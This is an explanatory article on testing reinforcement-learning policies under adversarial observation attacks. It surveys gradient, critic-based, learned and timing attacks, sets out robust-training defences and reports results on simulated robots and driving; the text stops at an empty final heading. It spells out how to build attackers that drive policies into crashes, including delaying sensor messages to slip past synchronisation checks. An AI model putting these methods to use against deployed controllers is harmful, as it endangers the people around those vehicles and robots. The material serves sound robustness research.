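# Evaluating policy safety under adversarial observations at test time

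## What does it mean to attack a policy's observations?

A policy is the part of an AI system that turns the system's observations into actions. The policy of a self-driving car takes in a position, a speed and perhaps camera frames, and outputs a steering angle and a throttle setting. A policy is usually a neural network, and in robotics and game playing it is often trained by reinforcement learning. The network acts, typically in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward for each result. An algorithm then adjusts the network to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely.

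An observation attack falsifies the inputs to a policy without changing the policy's network or the physical system, such as a car and the road it drives on. To evaluate safety under such attacks, a tester lets an attacker falsify a trained policy's observations within a stated limit and counts the collisions, falls or other violations that follow.

An attack on a policy's observations changes what the policy sees but not the environment itself, so it can do harm only by changing the policy's action. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020), Zhang, Chen and colleagues give the example of a car that plans its route from a GPS reading. Suppose the car is one metre from a wall on its left, but the GPS places it three metres away. A policy trained to keep two metres of clearance steers left. This would be correct at the reported position,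 but the car is closer to the wall than that and hits it. Similarly, Zhang, Chen and colleagues noted in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) that altering the picture of an Atari game does not move anything in the game's simulator.

### The decision process and its safety limit

The standard model of this loop is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a rule p(s′ | s, a) giving the probability that the world moves from state s to state s′ after action a, a reward R(s, a, s′), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the world got there. A policy π assigns a probability π(a | s) to each action in each state. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest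 expected total reward,

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ],

where E is the average over everything random in a run. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 percent of an immediate one.

Nothing in J(π) concerns safety unless someone builds it into the reward. Safe reinforcement learning keeps a second account instead. A constrained Markov decision process adds a safety cost c(s, a, s′), which is zero on harmless steps and positive when something goes wrong, and a limit κ (kappa). If C(π) is the expected discounted sum of these costs, the problem becomes

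maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ κ.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, call a policy feasible if it meets the safety limit. They track reward and safety separately because the losses are not comparable. Arriving late loses a car some reward, while hitting an obstacle may kill someone, and a single total would let a fast enough trip make up for a collision.

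The limit applies to average cost, so with κ above zero a feasible policy may still crash in some runs. The average is taken over runs in which the policy receives true readings, so a policy can satisfy C(π) ≤ κ and still have no limit on its cost when the readings are false. Testers also usually count cost a little differently from trainers. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines the training limit on discounted cost but scores attacks by the plain sum of cost over an episode, where a violation at the end counts as much as one at the start.

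### Adding the attacker

The 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues adds an attacker to a Markov decision process and calls the result a state-adversarial Markov decision process. The only additions are a function ν (nu), which takes the true state s and returns a false one, ν(s), and a set B(s) of the false states that the attacker may present when the true state is s.

1. The world is in state sₜ.
2. The attacker reads sₜ and picks ν(sₜ) from B(sₜ).
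3. The policy receives ν(sₜ) and draws an action aₜ from π(· | ν(sₜ)).
4. The world moves to sₜ₊₁ with probability p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), and the reward and safety cost follow from the true states.

The attacker's false observation appears in step 3 but not in step 4. Seen from outside, the car is following a different policy, written π∘ν in the literature, in which ν falsifies the observation and π then acts on it. The safety question is whether C(π∘ν) stays below κ when C(π) does.

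Some papers separate the state from the sensor reading, but the structure is the same. Fan and colleagues write the reading as o = h(s) and let the attacker add a disturbance δ to it, so the policy acts on o + δ while the physical state evolves as before.

The set B(s) carries most of the weight in any result. An attacker who may report any position whatever can draw out any action the policy would take anywhere, and then the problem becomes trivial, so researchers restrict the false states to neighbours of the true one. The usual choice allows every coordinate of the observation to move by at most ε:

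B(s) = { ŝ : |ŝᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ ε for every coordinate i }.

This is an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around s, and ε is the perturbation budget. If a car's position has two coordinates and ε = 2 metres, the attacker may shift the reported position two metres east and two metres north at once, about 2.8 metres in total. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) defines the budget as a limit on each step, not a total across steps, so an attacker may use all of it every time.

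The units of ε also matter, because the same value may be a far stronger attack in one paper than in another. For simulated robots, Zhang and colleagues applied ε to rescaled coordinates, with values such as 0.05 for a two-legged walker and 0.2 for a four-legged "ant". For Atari games they used 1/255, which is one brightness step of an 8-bit pixel. Fan and colleagues applied ε to raw coordinates, before any rescaling inside the controller, with values from 0.003 in a driving simulator to 0.20 for some simulated cars and drones.

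A policy that is optimal for the ordinary process can be worthless for the state-adversarial one, in which an attacker falsifies the states the policy observes. Zhang and colleagues built a toy environment with three states in which the best policy takes action 2 in the first state and action 1 in the other two. An attacker who reports the second state when the truth is the first, and the first state in the other two cases, reduces that policy's total reward to zero. A policy that picks actions at random in every state is useless by ordinary standards, but it still collects some reward under this attack because it ignores its observations. The example has no neural network, so part of the weakness comes from acting on observations at all.

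Engineers have long modelled bad sensors, usually with a partially observable Markov decision process, which allows wrong readings but draws them from fixed probabilities. A noisy GPS receiver, for example, errs to the left about as often as to the right, wherever the walls are, whereas an attacker chooses errors that steer the vehicle towards a wall.

### Attacks on other parts of the loop

The observation is one of four exchanges between policy and world that an attacker can corrupt at each time step, according to *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023). The others are the state, the action and the reward.

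A state attack shoves the car sideways, so the GPS reading may be accurate but the car really is in the wrong place. An action attack intercepts the steering command after the policy issues it. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) describes two standard models of this. In one, the attacker's action replaces the policy's with a fixed probability. In the other, the two actions are always blended. A reward attack falsifies the score, which can ruin training. A finished policy no longer uses the score to choose its actions, so the survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) leaves reward attacks out of robustness in use.

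Dynamics attacks change the rule p itself. Examples in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) include injected forces and shifted physical parameters. For the car, this would mean ice on the road or a heavier load. Schott and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of attack by how they affect the future. A change in dynamics alters everything that follows, while a false observation alters the future only if it changes the policy's decision at that step.

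An opponent in the same environment is harder to classify. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recounts that in a two-player game, an opponent trained specifically to beat a well-trained player can easily do so. This is an attack through the state, because the victim's observations, though strange, accurately reflect how the opponent is behaving.

The distinctions matter because the term "robust reinforcement learning" covers all of these cases. A paper may report that a policy is robust after testing it with heavier limbs and slippery floors. Zhang and colleagues warned in 2021 against confusing robustness to changed physics with robustness to false observations. Evidence of one is not evidence of the other.

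### Three meanings of training-time perturbation

A similar ambiguity surrounds "training-time perturbation", a phrase that covers three practices with different aims.

Test-time attacks differ mainly from perturbations that developers apply to observations during training to make a policy robust. Kos and Song (2017) tried an early version of this training in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*. They trained an agent on the Atari game Pong until it played optimally, then continued training it while perturbing every frame, either with random noise or with perturbations calculated to mislead it. When they froze the agent and tested it under new perturbations, it withstood some calculated attacks, including some larger than those it had trained on. They called the result preliminary and said that other methods of attack might still succeed. They also found that calculated perturbations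 could be far smaller than random noise and still harm the agent's performance, so saying that a policy was trained with noise is different from saying that it was trained against attacks.

Andam and colleagues divide later methods into two families. Attack-driven methods train the policy on runs in which an attacker has falsified the observations. Regularisation methods add a penalty to the training objective, without collecting such runs. In the best-known version, the penalty grows with the largest change in the policy's output that a false state in B(s) could cause. Both families aim at good behaviour under the worst perturbation in the set, but they can only approximate that perturbation.

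Domain randomisation varies the simulated world during training so that a policy will still work on the real machine. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017) describes a robot trained to handle a puck on a table with 95 randomised parameters, including the mass of each robot link, the friction of the puck, the height of the table and the time between actions. Observation noise was also randomised, so the practice overlaps a little with robustness training. But the noise was drawn independently for each feature, not chosen to cause harm, so it had almost no chance of pointing in the harmful direction step after step. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) says that randomisation can help when the real system falls within or near the variations seen in training, but that it guarantees nothing about arbitrary conditions.

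Poisoning has the opposite purpose, which is to make the policy worse by corrupting its training. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), sorts attacks by stage and places poisoning at the training stage. It uses the term "evasion" for attacks on a trained model's inputs, and observation attacks at test time fall into this category. Some attacks involve both stages, such as the backdoors that *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) reviews, where an attacker plants a trigger during training and activates it after deployment.

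### The first test-time attacks and the order of events

Until 2017, most research on small input changes that mislead a neural network dealt with supervised learning, such as image classification. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) extended this work to reinforcement learning. Huang and colleagues took policies that had already learned to play well and altered the observations they received during play. An earlier report had instead studied an adversary who disrupts an agent's training so that it learns nothing useful.

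The experiments used four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) and three training algorithms, kept only the best-performing policies for each combination, and averaged the score over ten runs. Every combination was vulnerable. With pixel brightness scaled from 0 to 1, a change of at most 0.001 per pixel cut the score by half or more in many cases. That is about a quarter of one step on the 8-bit scale, so converting the altered image back to 8-bit form makes it indistinguishable from the original. When the limit applied to the total change in the image instead of the change per pixel, the attack on Pong drew a fake ball below the real one, and the policy missed the real one.

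The experiment showed that playing well in training does not protect a policy from attack at test time. It did not measure safety, because an Atari score does not record harm separately. Making a change too small for the 8-bit format to represent requires writing directly to the network's input, which someone standing in front of a camera could not do.

Its order of events became standard. Developers train a policy, with or without perturbations, then freeze its parameters and deploy it, often with other components attached. Fan and colleagues count the complete controller as the victim, including a filter that limits speed near the road's edge. The attacker chooses ν only after these steps. McMahan and colleagues describe this as a game in which the defender moves first and the attacker gives the best reply to that move. For an attacker interested in safety violations, the best reply is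 the ν that maximizes C(π∘ν) within the limits set by B(s), with π held fixed.

The attacker has a large advantage because it moves second, after the policy is fixed. McMahan and colleagues showed that the attacker then faces a Markov decision process, which standard methods can solve efficiently if the original one is small enough to write out. They also proved that finding a policy that holds up against every attack, as the defender must, is NP-hard in general when observations can be attacked, even to solve approximately. The attacker still moves second if the defender trains against attacks, because those attacks respond to versions of the policy that later updates replace, while the test-time attacker responds to the version in use.

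## How is an attacker built for a finished policy?

At each time step, an attacker on a finished policy picks a false observation ŝ from the allowed set B(s). Methods for choosing it differ mostly in how far ahead they look. The weakest ignore consequences, while the strongest learn over many runs which false observations lead to the lowest total reward. Nearly all of them aim to lower the policy's reward, which is not the same as causing harm.

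### Attacks that only disturb the next action

The simplest attack adds random noise, usually a number between −ε and ε, to each coordinate of the observation. It requires no knowledge of the policy but is usually weak. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) reports attacks on a policy that averaged 20.5 in Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21. Random noise reduced the average to 19.9, while a single calculated step with the same maximum perturbation size reduced it to −20.6.

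That calculated step uses the gradient. An attacker who has the policy's parameters can work out how a small change in each input would affect any number computed from the output. In a game with a few possible actions, the usual choice is a loss L that grows as the policy becomes less likely to take its preferred action. The one-step attack, called the fast gradient sign method, moves every coordinate by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

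ŝ = s + ε · sign(∇ₛL(s)).

Huang and colleagues used this method in their 2017 experiments on Atari games. It treats the loss as linear across B(s), which is only roughly true of a neural network. The multi-step version, projected gradient descent, takes K steps of size ε/K and recalculates the gradient after each one. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues used ten steps and a budget of one 8-bit brightness level to lower the score of an undefended Pong policy from 21 to −21, and that of a Freeway policy from 34 to 0. Both policies were deep Q-networks (DQNs), which estimate the value of every action and choose the one with the highest estimate.

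Both versions need white-box access, and both succeed whenever they change the policy's action, even if the new action is nearly as good. Taking more gradient steps does not fix this. In Space Invaders, Qiaoben and colleagues cut a DQN's average score from 509 to 80 with one step and only to 172 with ten. Each average covers five episodes, too few to conclude that one step works better than ten, but the extra computation clearly helped little.

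Robots usually have continuous actions, such as joint torques, so there is no single preferred action to displace. For these, Zhang and colleagues proposed the maximal action difference attack in 2020. It looks for the false observation that changes the policy's action distribution the most:

maximise D_KL( π(· | s) ‖ π(· | ŝ) ) over ŝ in B(s),

where D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Many robot policies output an average action and add random noise of fixed spread. For them, the divergence comes down to the squared distance between the average action at s and the average action at ŝ, scaled by the noise.

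The distance is zero at ŝ = s, which is its minimum, so the gradient there is also zero and an attacker that only follows the gradient never leaves the true observation. Adding random noise to each step solves this.

The maximal action difference attack needs only the policy's parameters, but a large change in action may do no damage. In the 2020 experiments, one simulated two-legged walker scored 4,620 without an attack and 4,469 under this one. An attack that accounted for how much harm each action would do reduced the same walker's score to 914 within the same budget.

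### Attacks that estimate what an action costs

To estimate that cost, an attacker can use an action-value function Q(s, a): the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Some training algorithms learn a network for this, called a critic. A critic-based attack uses gradient steps to minimise

Q(s, π(ŝ)),

where the true state s is in the first position and the false one appears only inside the policy. Zhang and colleagues found that an earlier version of the attack had calculated its gradient with the false state in both positions. That amounts to looking for a place where the policy would do badly, but the car is not in that place. A false position beside a wall has a low value, yet the action it provokes, steering away from the wall, may be harmless where the car really is.

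The critic's accuracy limits the attack. Training may have left the critic inaccurate in the regions the attacker cares about, and a tester may not have the critic, because the policy does not use it after training. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common training algorithm for simulated robots, learns the value V(s) of a state but not the value of an action. An attacker who has only V can minimise V(ŝ), but this repeats the mistake about the wall. In the 2020 experiments, a simulated humanoid scored about 5,271 without an attack and 5,495 under this one.

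Robust Sarsa avoids the problem by learning a new Q for the finished policy. (Sarsa is an older algorithm named after the sequence it learns from: state, action, reward, state, action.) The attacker runs the policy, records sequences (s, a, r, s′, a′), and trains a network to minimise

Σ [ r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]² + λ Σ max [ Q(s, â) − Q(s, a) ]²,

where the maximum is over actions â close to a, and λ sets the weight of the second sum. The first sum makes the values consistent from one step to the next. The second penalises a network whose value jumps when the action barely changes, because such jumps create steep gradients that correspond to nothing in the environment, and the attack would follow them.

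On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the attack without the second sum cut the reward from 3,168 to 2,757, and the full attack cut it to 779. On the humanoid, the simpler attack lowered the reward more, to 716 compared with 1,036 for the full attack, so the penalty usually helps but not always.

To use Robust Sarsa, an attacker needs the policy's parameters and must be able to run the policy and see the rewards. The method's flaw is that Q gives the value of one bad action followed by normal behaviour, whereas the attack continues at the next step. A skid that the policy could easily correct may be fatal if the attacker also falsifies the readings needed to correct it. Qiaoben and colleagues call the assumption of normal behaviour pessimistic on the attacker's part, because it supposes that the attacked policy will perform about as well as the original.

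They also used small grids to show why disturbing the policy at every step can miss the worst case. In one grid, the best route to the goal and the route to a penalty cell pass through the same cell and leave it by the same move. An attack that always makes the preferred move less likely turns the agent away from both the goal and the penalty. The most damaging attacker would leave the agent alone in that cell and mislead it afterwards. Letting the attack skip some steps does not fully solve this, because it still does not control which wrong move the agent makes at the steps it attacks. In a second grid, the resulting move does not lead to the penalty.

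### The learned attacker

Reinforcement learning is designed for this kind of planning. McMahan and colleagues showed that an attacker facing a fixed policy has an ordinary Markov decision process to solve. Zhang and colleagues had already proved a counterpart for observation attacks as a lemma in 2020, and their proof also shows how to build the attacker.

By the lemma, if a policy π is fixed and acts only on the current observation, then the strongest possible attacker on π is the optimal policy of an ordinary decision process. This process has the following parts.

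- Its states are the true states s.
- Its action is the false observation ŝ.
- Its transition rule is p̂(s′ | s, ŝ) = Σₐ π(a | ŝ) p(s′ | s, a).
- Its reward is −r, the negative of what the policy earns. If ŝ lies outside B(s), the reward is instead a large negative constant C.

Suppose a driving policy accelerates with probability 0.9 and brakes with probability 0.1 when it is told the road is clear. If the attacker reports a clear road, then nine times in ten the car accelerates from its true position, and otherwise it brakes. The attacker can therefore treat the policy's action probabilities as part of the environment, like friction.

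The reward in the lemma is an average, because the attacker's move and the resulting state s′ do not settle which action the policy took:

R̂(s, ŝ, s′) = − Σₐ π(a | ŝ) p(s′ | s, a) R(s, a, s′) / Σₐ π(a | ŝ) p(s′ | s, a).

This weights each action by how likely it is to have been the one that led to s′. The constant C is so low that a single forbidden report costs more than the attacker could ever recover, so the optimal attacker never makes one. Among permitted reports, the attacker's value is exactly the policy's value with the sign reversed, and maximising the first minimises the second. The worst-case value of the policy therefore satisfies

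V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ].

A strongest attacker therefore exists and does not need to randomise. If the states are few enough to list, a computer can find V by starting from any guess and repeatedly applying the equation to every state. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.99 the error halves within about 69 sweeps.

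In 2021, Zhang and colleagues built an attacker for a finished policy in a gridworld with a start, a target worth +1 and several traps worth −1 each. The policy was a table of the best move for every cell, and without an attacker it always reached the target. The attacker could shift the reported position by one cell up, down, left or right. These shifts were enough to drive the agent into a trap repeatedly, so its undiscounted reward fell without limit.

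Like the three-state example, this one involves no neural network. The policy fails because the right move in one cell is the wrong move in the next. Memory can help. When the same attacker was held fixed, a planning program found a policy with eight internal memory states that earned close to the full reward, but the attacker could not adapt to the new policy.

Robots have too many states to list, so the 2021 method approximates the optimal attacker with a second neural network. The training loop has six steps.

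1. Freeze the policy π and give the attacker's network random parameters.
2. Feed the true state s to the attacker, which outputs a change Δ with one number for every coordinate.
3. Clip s + Δ so that no coordinate has moved by more than ε. The result is ŝ, and the clipping makes the constant C unnecessary.
4. Feed ŝ to π, carry out the action it chooses, and read off the reward r and the next true state s′.
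5. Store (s, Δ, −r, s′) as the attacker's experience.
6. After a batch of such steps, update the attacker with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm (PPO in these experiments) and return to step 2.

The loop is a black-box method because it never uses the policy's gradients. It is still demanding, since it requires the true states, the rewards and permission to run the policy many times.

The weakness of a learned attacker is that its training can fail, as any reinforcement learning can. Results vary with the learning rate and other settings, so Zhang and colleagues trained 100 to 200 attackers against each policy and reported the lowest reward that any of them achieved. They put "optimal" in quotation marks when they named the attack. The lemma guarantees that a worst case exists, but a trained attacker's result only shows that the worst case is at least that bad.

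### Searching over actions instead of observations

The learned attacker must output as many numbers as the observation contains, which is 111 for the four-legged Ant and more than 6,000 for an Atari frame. Yet an Atari game has at most 18 actions, and an altered frame affects the game only through the action the policy takes in response.

*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) uses this to split the search in two. In its method, PA-AD (policy adversarial actor director), a "director" chooses how the policy should misbehave, and an "actor" finds an observation that causes that misbehavior.

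The director is a reinforcement learner that receives the true state. If the policy always takes its top-rated action, the director outputs a target action, such as "move down". If the policy randomises, the director outputs one number per action to indicate whether that action's probability should rise or fall. These numbers sum to zero.

The actor learns nothing. It uses the policy's gradients to search B(s) for the observation that pushes the policy furthest in the requested direction. For a named target action a*, it maximises

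π(a* | ŝ) − max π(a | ŝ) over all other actions a.

The policy then acts on ŝ, and the director receives −r and updates itself. Sun and colleagues proved that at least one of the strongest attacks always pushes the policy as far as the budget allows in some direction, so the director can choose only directions without weakening the strongest possible attack. The proof assumes that the director and the actor both solve their problems exactly, but in practice both approximate. The actor also needs the policy's parameters, so the method does not work with only black-box access.

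On Atari games the split made a large difference. Sun and colleagues trained PA-AD and the 2021 learned attacker for the same number of steps, with perturbation budgets far below one 8-bit brightness level. In Pong, the learned attacker lowered a DQN's score from 21 to 20, while PA-AD lowered it to −21. In Road Runner, where the policy scored about 46,300 unattacked, the learned attacker lowered the score to 43,600 and PA-AD reduced it to 0. The simple gradient attack of Huang and colleagues lowered the scores to −10 and 17,000 in the same two games. On images, the learned attacker did worse than a method that does not plan, despite its optimality theorem, because its training never got near the optimum.

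Qiaoben and colleagues first trained a separate "deceptive" policy to earn as little reward as possible, without involving the policy under attack. Then, at each time step, they used gradients to find the observation that made the victim imitate the deceptive policy most closely. Ten gradient steps towards this target reduced the Space Invaders score from 509 to 0, while ten steps aimed only at disrupting the victim reduced it to 172.

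The deceptive policy may call for actions that no observation in B(s) can provoke, and the proof that this attack outperforms its rivals holds only when the victim can be made to imitate that policy closely enough. PA-AD's director has less of this problem because it learns from the victim's actual behavior.

### Results on undefended robots in 2021

This table gives average rewards over 50 episodes for four simulated robots trained with PPO and no defence. The results come from the 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues, except for the PA-AD column, which comes from Sun and colleagues, who used the same settings.

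| Robot (ε) | No attack | Random noise | Critic-based | Maximal action difference | Robust Sarsa | Learned attacker | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (0.075) | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,464 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker2d (0.05) | 4,472 | 3,007 | 3,424 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah (0.15) | 7,117 | 5,486 | 5,761 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant (0.15) | 5,687 | 5,261 | 4,934 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

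The policy and the budget are the same across each row. A tester who tried only random noise on Ant would have reported that it kept 93 percent of its reward, but an attacker with the same budget could make the reward negative. Under the robust Sarsa attack, Ant and HalfCheetah failed and stopped moving, which leaves a small positive reward. The learned attacker made them run backwards, which gives a negative reward.

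The column order is only a rough ranking. The critic-based attack did less damage than random noise on two of the four robots, as one might expect when PPO supplies no action values. PA-AD did far more damage than the learned attacker on Ant, but less on HalfCheetah, whose observation has only 17 coordinates.

The strength of a learned attacker also depends on who trains it. When Qiaoben and colleagues ran the same attack on the Ant policy that Zhang and colleagues had released, the policy's reward was −493 instead of −872. Under Qiaoben and colleagues' own two-stage attack, it was −841.

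These figures are dated, and they describe small, unhardened networks with two hidden layers of 64 units each. The same attackers also lower the reward of hardened policies, though generally by less.

### Choosing the moment

The attacks above can falsify every observation in an episode. An attacker that can intervene only a limited number of times has to save its interventions for the moments when they will do the most damage. Early attacks of this kind, including one by Kos and Song, used a rule of thumb based on the current state to decide when to intervene. Qiaoben and colleagues point out that these early attacks were meant to reduce the number of interventions, not to increase the harm.

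The more recent *STA* (Xiong and Chang, 2026) describes a "split temporal adversary" for cars that combine several sensors. The attack learns when to replace one sensor's current reading with its reading from ten steps earlier. It adds no noise and leaves the other sensor unchanged. The camera may then show an earlier view of the road while the speed and planned route are up to date.

This attack misleads the policy by combining genuine sensor readings from different times. Software that synchronises sensors typically compares time stamps without checking whether the contents match, so an attacker who can delay messages or alter their stamps may get past it. The attack budget limits the number of interventions and sets no ε, so how much an observation changes depends on how fast the scene is changing.

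The attacker receives the sensor readings, the action the policy would take on the true readings, and the number of interventions it has left. It does not need the policy's parameters. At each step it decides whether to intervene and which sensor to delay, and training adjusts the choice of sensor only on steps where it intervened. It receives a fixed reward for a collision and zero otherwise, so unlike the attackers above, it is trained directly to cause a safety violation.

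Xiong and Chang tested it in the driving simulator CARLA, in one town with dense traffic, allowing 30 interventions in episodes of at most 50 steps. They froze each driving policy before training an attacker against it. The policies came from PPO, soft actor-critic (SAC, another standard algorithm), a reimplementation of a robust driving method called DARRL, and a method that uses a vision-language model. The table shows the percentage of episodes that ended in a collision.

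| Driving policy | No attack | Random delays, one sensor | Random delays, both sensors | Gradient-based rival | Split temporal attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 6.8 | 4.0 | 12.0 | 16.8 | 35.6 |
| SAC | 2.8 | 4.0 | 5.2 | 16.8 | 18.2 |
| DARRL | 2.8 | 4.4 | 6.8 | 32.2 | 18.6 |
| Vision-language | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 62.0 |

Random delays falsify the readings in the same way as learned delays, so comparing the two is the fairest test of timing. Against PPO, random delays to one sensor used 29.5 interventions per episode, almost the full allowance, and caused no more collisions than normal driving. Learned delays used 24.2 and caused collisions in more than a third of episodes.

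The gradient-based attack also learns when to act, but it adds calculated noise to readings instead of delaying them, so its column mainly shows how the two kinds of falsification compare. Against SAC, the two attacks' results are too close to tell apart with five sets of 50 episodes. Against DARRL, the gradient-based attack is clearly stronger, and Xiong and Chang conclude that resistance to one kind of attack does not imply resistance to the other.

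The vision-language result is the most striking, although it comes from one policy in one town. The policy takes camera images and a text instruction. The instruction stays the same throughout an episode, so the attacker could delay only the images and improve only its timing. Collisions rose from at most 2 percent with random delays to 62 percent with the attacker's timing.

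## Why can a policy trained on perturbations still fail at test time?

Robust training improves a policy against the attackers used during training, but a tester builds a new attacker against the finished policy. The policy can therefore earn high reward under attack in training but low reward in the test.

Let N be the set of all attackers that stay within the budget, and let T be the smaller set that training actually used. For any finished policy π,

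min over ν in N of J(π∘ν) ≤ min over ν in T of J(π∘ν),

because every attacker in T is also in N. The right-hand side is the most that a developer can learn from the training attackers, and the left-hand side is what a tester looks for. Sampling error aside, results against the training attackers can overstate the worst-case reward but cannot understate it.

Suppose the attacker in training always adds two metres to a car's reported distance from the wall on its left. The policy can defeat this attacker by subtracting two metres from every reading. If the attacker at test time subtracts two metres instead, the policy steers as if the car were four metres closer to the wall than it is. This error is twice the perturbation budget, whereas a policy that used the readings unchanged would be off by only two metres. Real training methods vary their attackers, which prevents a failure this simple,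 but developers still have to guess how the attacker will behave. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) describes the training attacker as imagined, because the actual one appears only at test time.

### Attacking is easier than defending

Defending against a fixed attacker is harder than attacking a fixed policy, which only requires solving an ordinary decision process. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues proved that finding the best policy against a fixed attacker means solving a partially observable decision process, in which the observations are the attacker's false states.

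The policy has difficulty because it must infer the car's position from perturbed readings. A reading of three metres might come from a car one metre or five metres from the wall, and the car should steer differently in each case. Earlier readings and steering commands may show which position is correct, so the best policy generally needs memory. Programs that compute such policies exactly can handle only fairly simple environments.

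McMahan and colleagues showed that finding an approximately optimal memoryless policy is NP-hard even against one fixed attack, because it amounts to solving a partially observable process, which was already known to be NP-hard. They also showed that observation attacks cause the difficulty. If the policy always sees the true state and the adversary can corrupt only states, actions and rewards, the problem becomes a turn-based game in which both sides see everything, and an algorithm can find the best defence in polynomial time. NP-hardness concerns the hardest cases, so a particular robot may still be easy to defend, but no efficient method will work for every environment unless P = NP.

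A best memoryless policy may not exist. Zhang and colleagues proved this in 2020 with their three-state environment, where the right action earns 1 at each step and the wrong action earns nothing. With γ = 0.99, a perfect policy has a value of 100. The attacker can report any state as any other. The table gives each policy's value under the strongest attack from each starting state.

| Policy | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
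|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy without an attacker | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random choice | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Always action 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always action 2 | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |

To earn 100 from state 2, a policy must take action 1 at every step, whatever state the attacker reports. That policy earns nothing from state 1, where choosing at random earns 50. So no memoryless policy is best from every starting state, and the developer has to decide which starting states matter most. An ordinary decision process with finitely many states and actions, by contrast, has a deterministic policy that is best from every starting state.

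### Training on attacked runs

The oldest kind of robust training perturbs some of the observations and leaves the learning algorithm unchanged. In *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*, Behzadan and Munir (2017) tested it on DQNs that had nearly finished learning Breakout and Pong. They attacked each observation with a fixed probability, using the one-step gradient method. At probabilities of 20 and 40 percent, the score fell and then recovered as the policy adapted, but at 80 and 100 percent it did not recover during the experiment.

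Behzadan and Munir concluded that policies trained under attack are also more robust at test time, but they used the same one-step attack method in training and testing. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues trained a Pong policy with half its frames under attack, then tested it against an attack that used ten gradient steps. The policy scored −21, the lowest possible score, under that attack and only 10.1 without an attack.

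Robots did worse when Zhang and colleagues trained PPO policies under a weak attack based on the state-value function V. Hopper scored 3,168 after ordinary training, 174 when the attacker was active on half the training steps, and 6 when it was active on all of them. These scores were measured without an attack, so the training itself had prevented the robot from learning to hop.

### Penalising changes in the action

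Zhang and colleagues proposed a penalty instead. Their method, SA-PPO, maximises

J(π) − λ Σₛ max over ŝ in B(s) of D_KL( π(· | s) ‖ π(· | ŝ) ),

where the sum runs over states visited in training and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The inner maximum is the quantity that the maximal action difference attack searches for. Training can approximate it with noisy gradient steps, or it can use convex relaxation, a technique that calculates an upper limit on how far the network's output can move anywhere in B(s). Reducing the upper limit limits the true maximum too.

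The penalty rests on a theorem that bounds the reward an attacker can take away. Andam and colleagues corrected the constant in the theorem and restated it as

J(π) − J(π∘ν*) ≤ [ 2 R_max / (1 − γ)² ] × D,

where ν* is the strongest attacker, R_max is the largest reward in absolute value, and D is the average total variation distance between the policy's action probabilities with and without the attack. This distance is the share of probability that the attack moves from some actions to others. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the constant is 20,000, while the whole return is at most 100. The theorem then guarantees something only if D is below 0.005. It gives a reason to expect the penalty to help, but no useful promise about a policy whose actions shift more than that.

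The penalty on changes in the action also does not encourage a policy to avoid states where a small deviation is dangerous. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, give the example of two routes home, one of which passes close to a bomb. Both routes earn the same reward without an attacker, and the penalty does not favor the safer one. A smooth policy may therefore take the route near the bomb, where an attacker needs to cause only a slight deviation for the policy to hit it.

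Their results on the Atari game BankHeist fit this explanation. A DQN trained with the smoothness penalty scored 1,245 without an attack. With attacks limited to three brightness levels, it scored 1,176 under ten-step gradient descent, which disturbs only the next action, and 489 under PA-AD, which plans ahead.

### Alternating with a learned attacker

Training needs an attacker that plans ahead to find the sequences of states where a policy is vulnerable. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues proposed alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), which alternates between training the attacker against a fixed policy and training the policy against a fixed attacker.

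1. Freeze the attacker, run the policy on the observations it falsifies, and update the policy to earn more reward.
2. Freeze the policy, run the attacker against it, and update the attacker to reduce that reward.

In their experiments, each side got one update per round. They also gave some policies memory with an LSTM, a network that carries information from one time step to the next, and combined the method with the smoothness penalty.

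### Estimating the worst case directly

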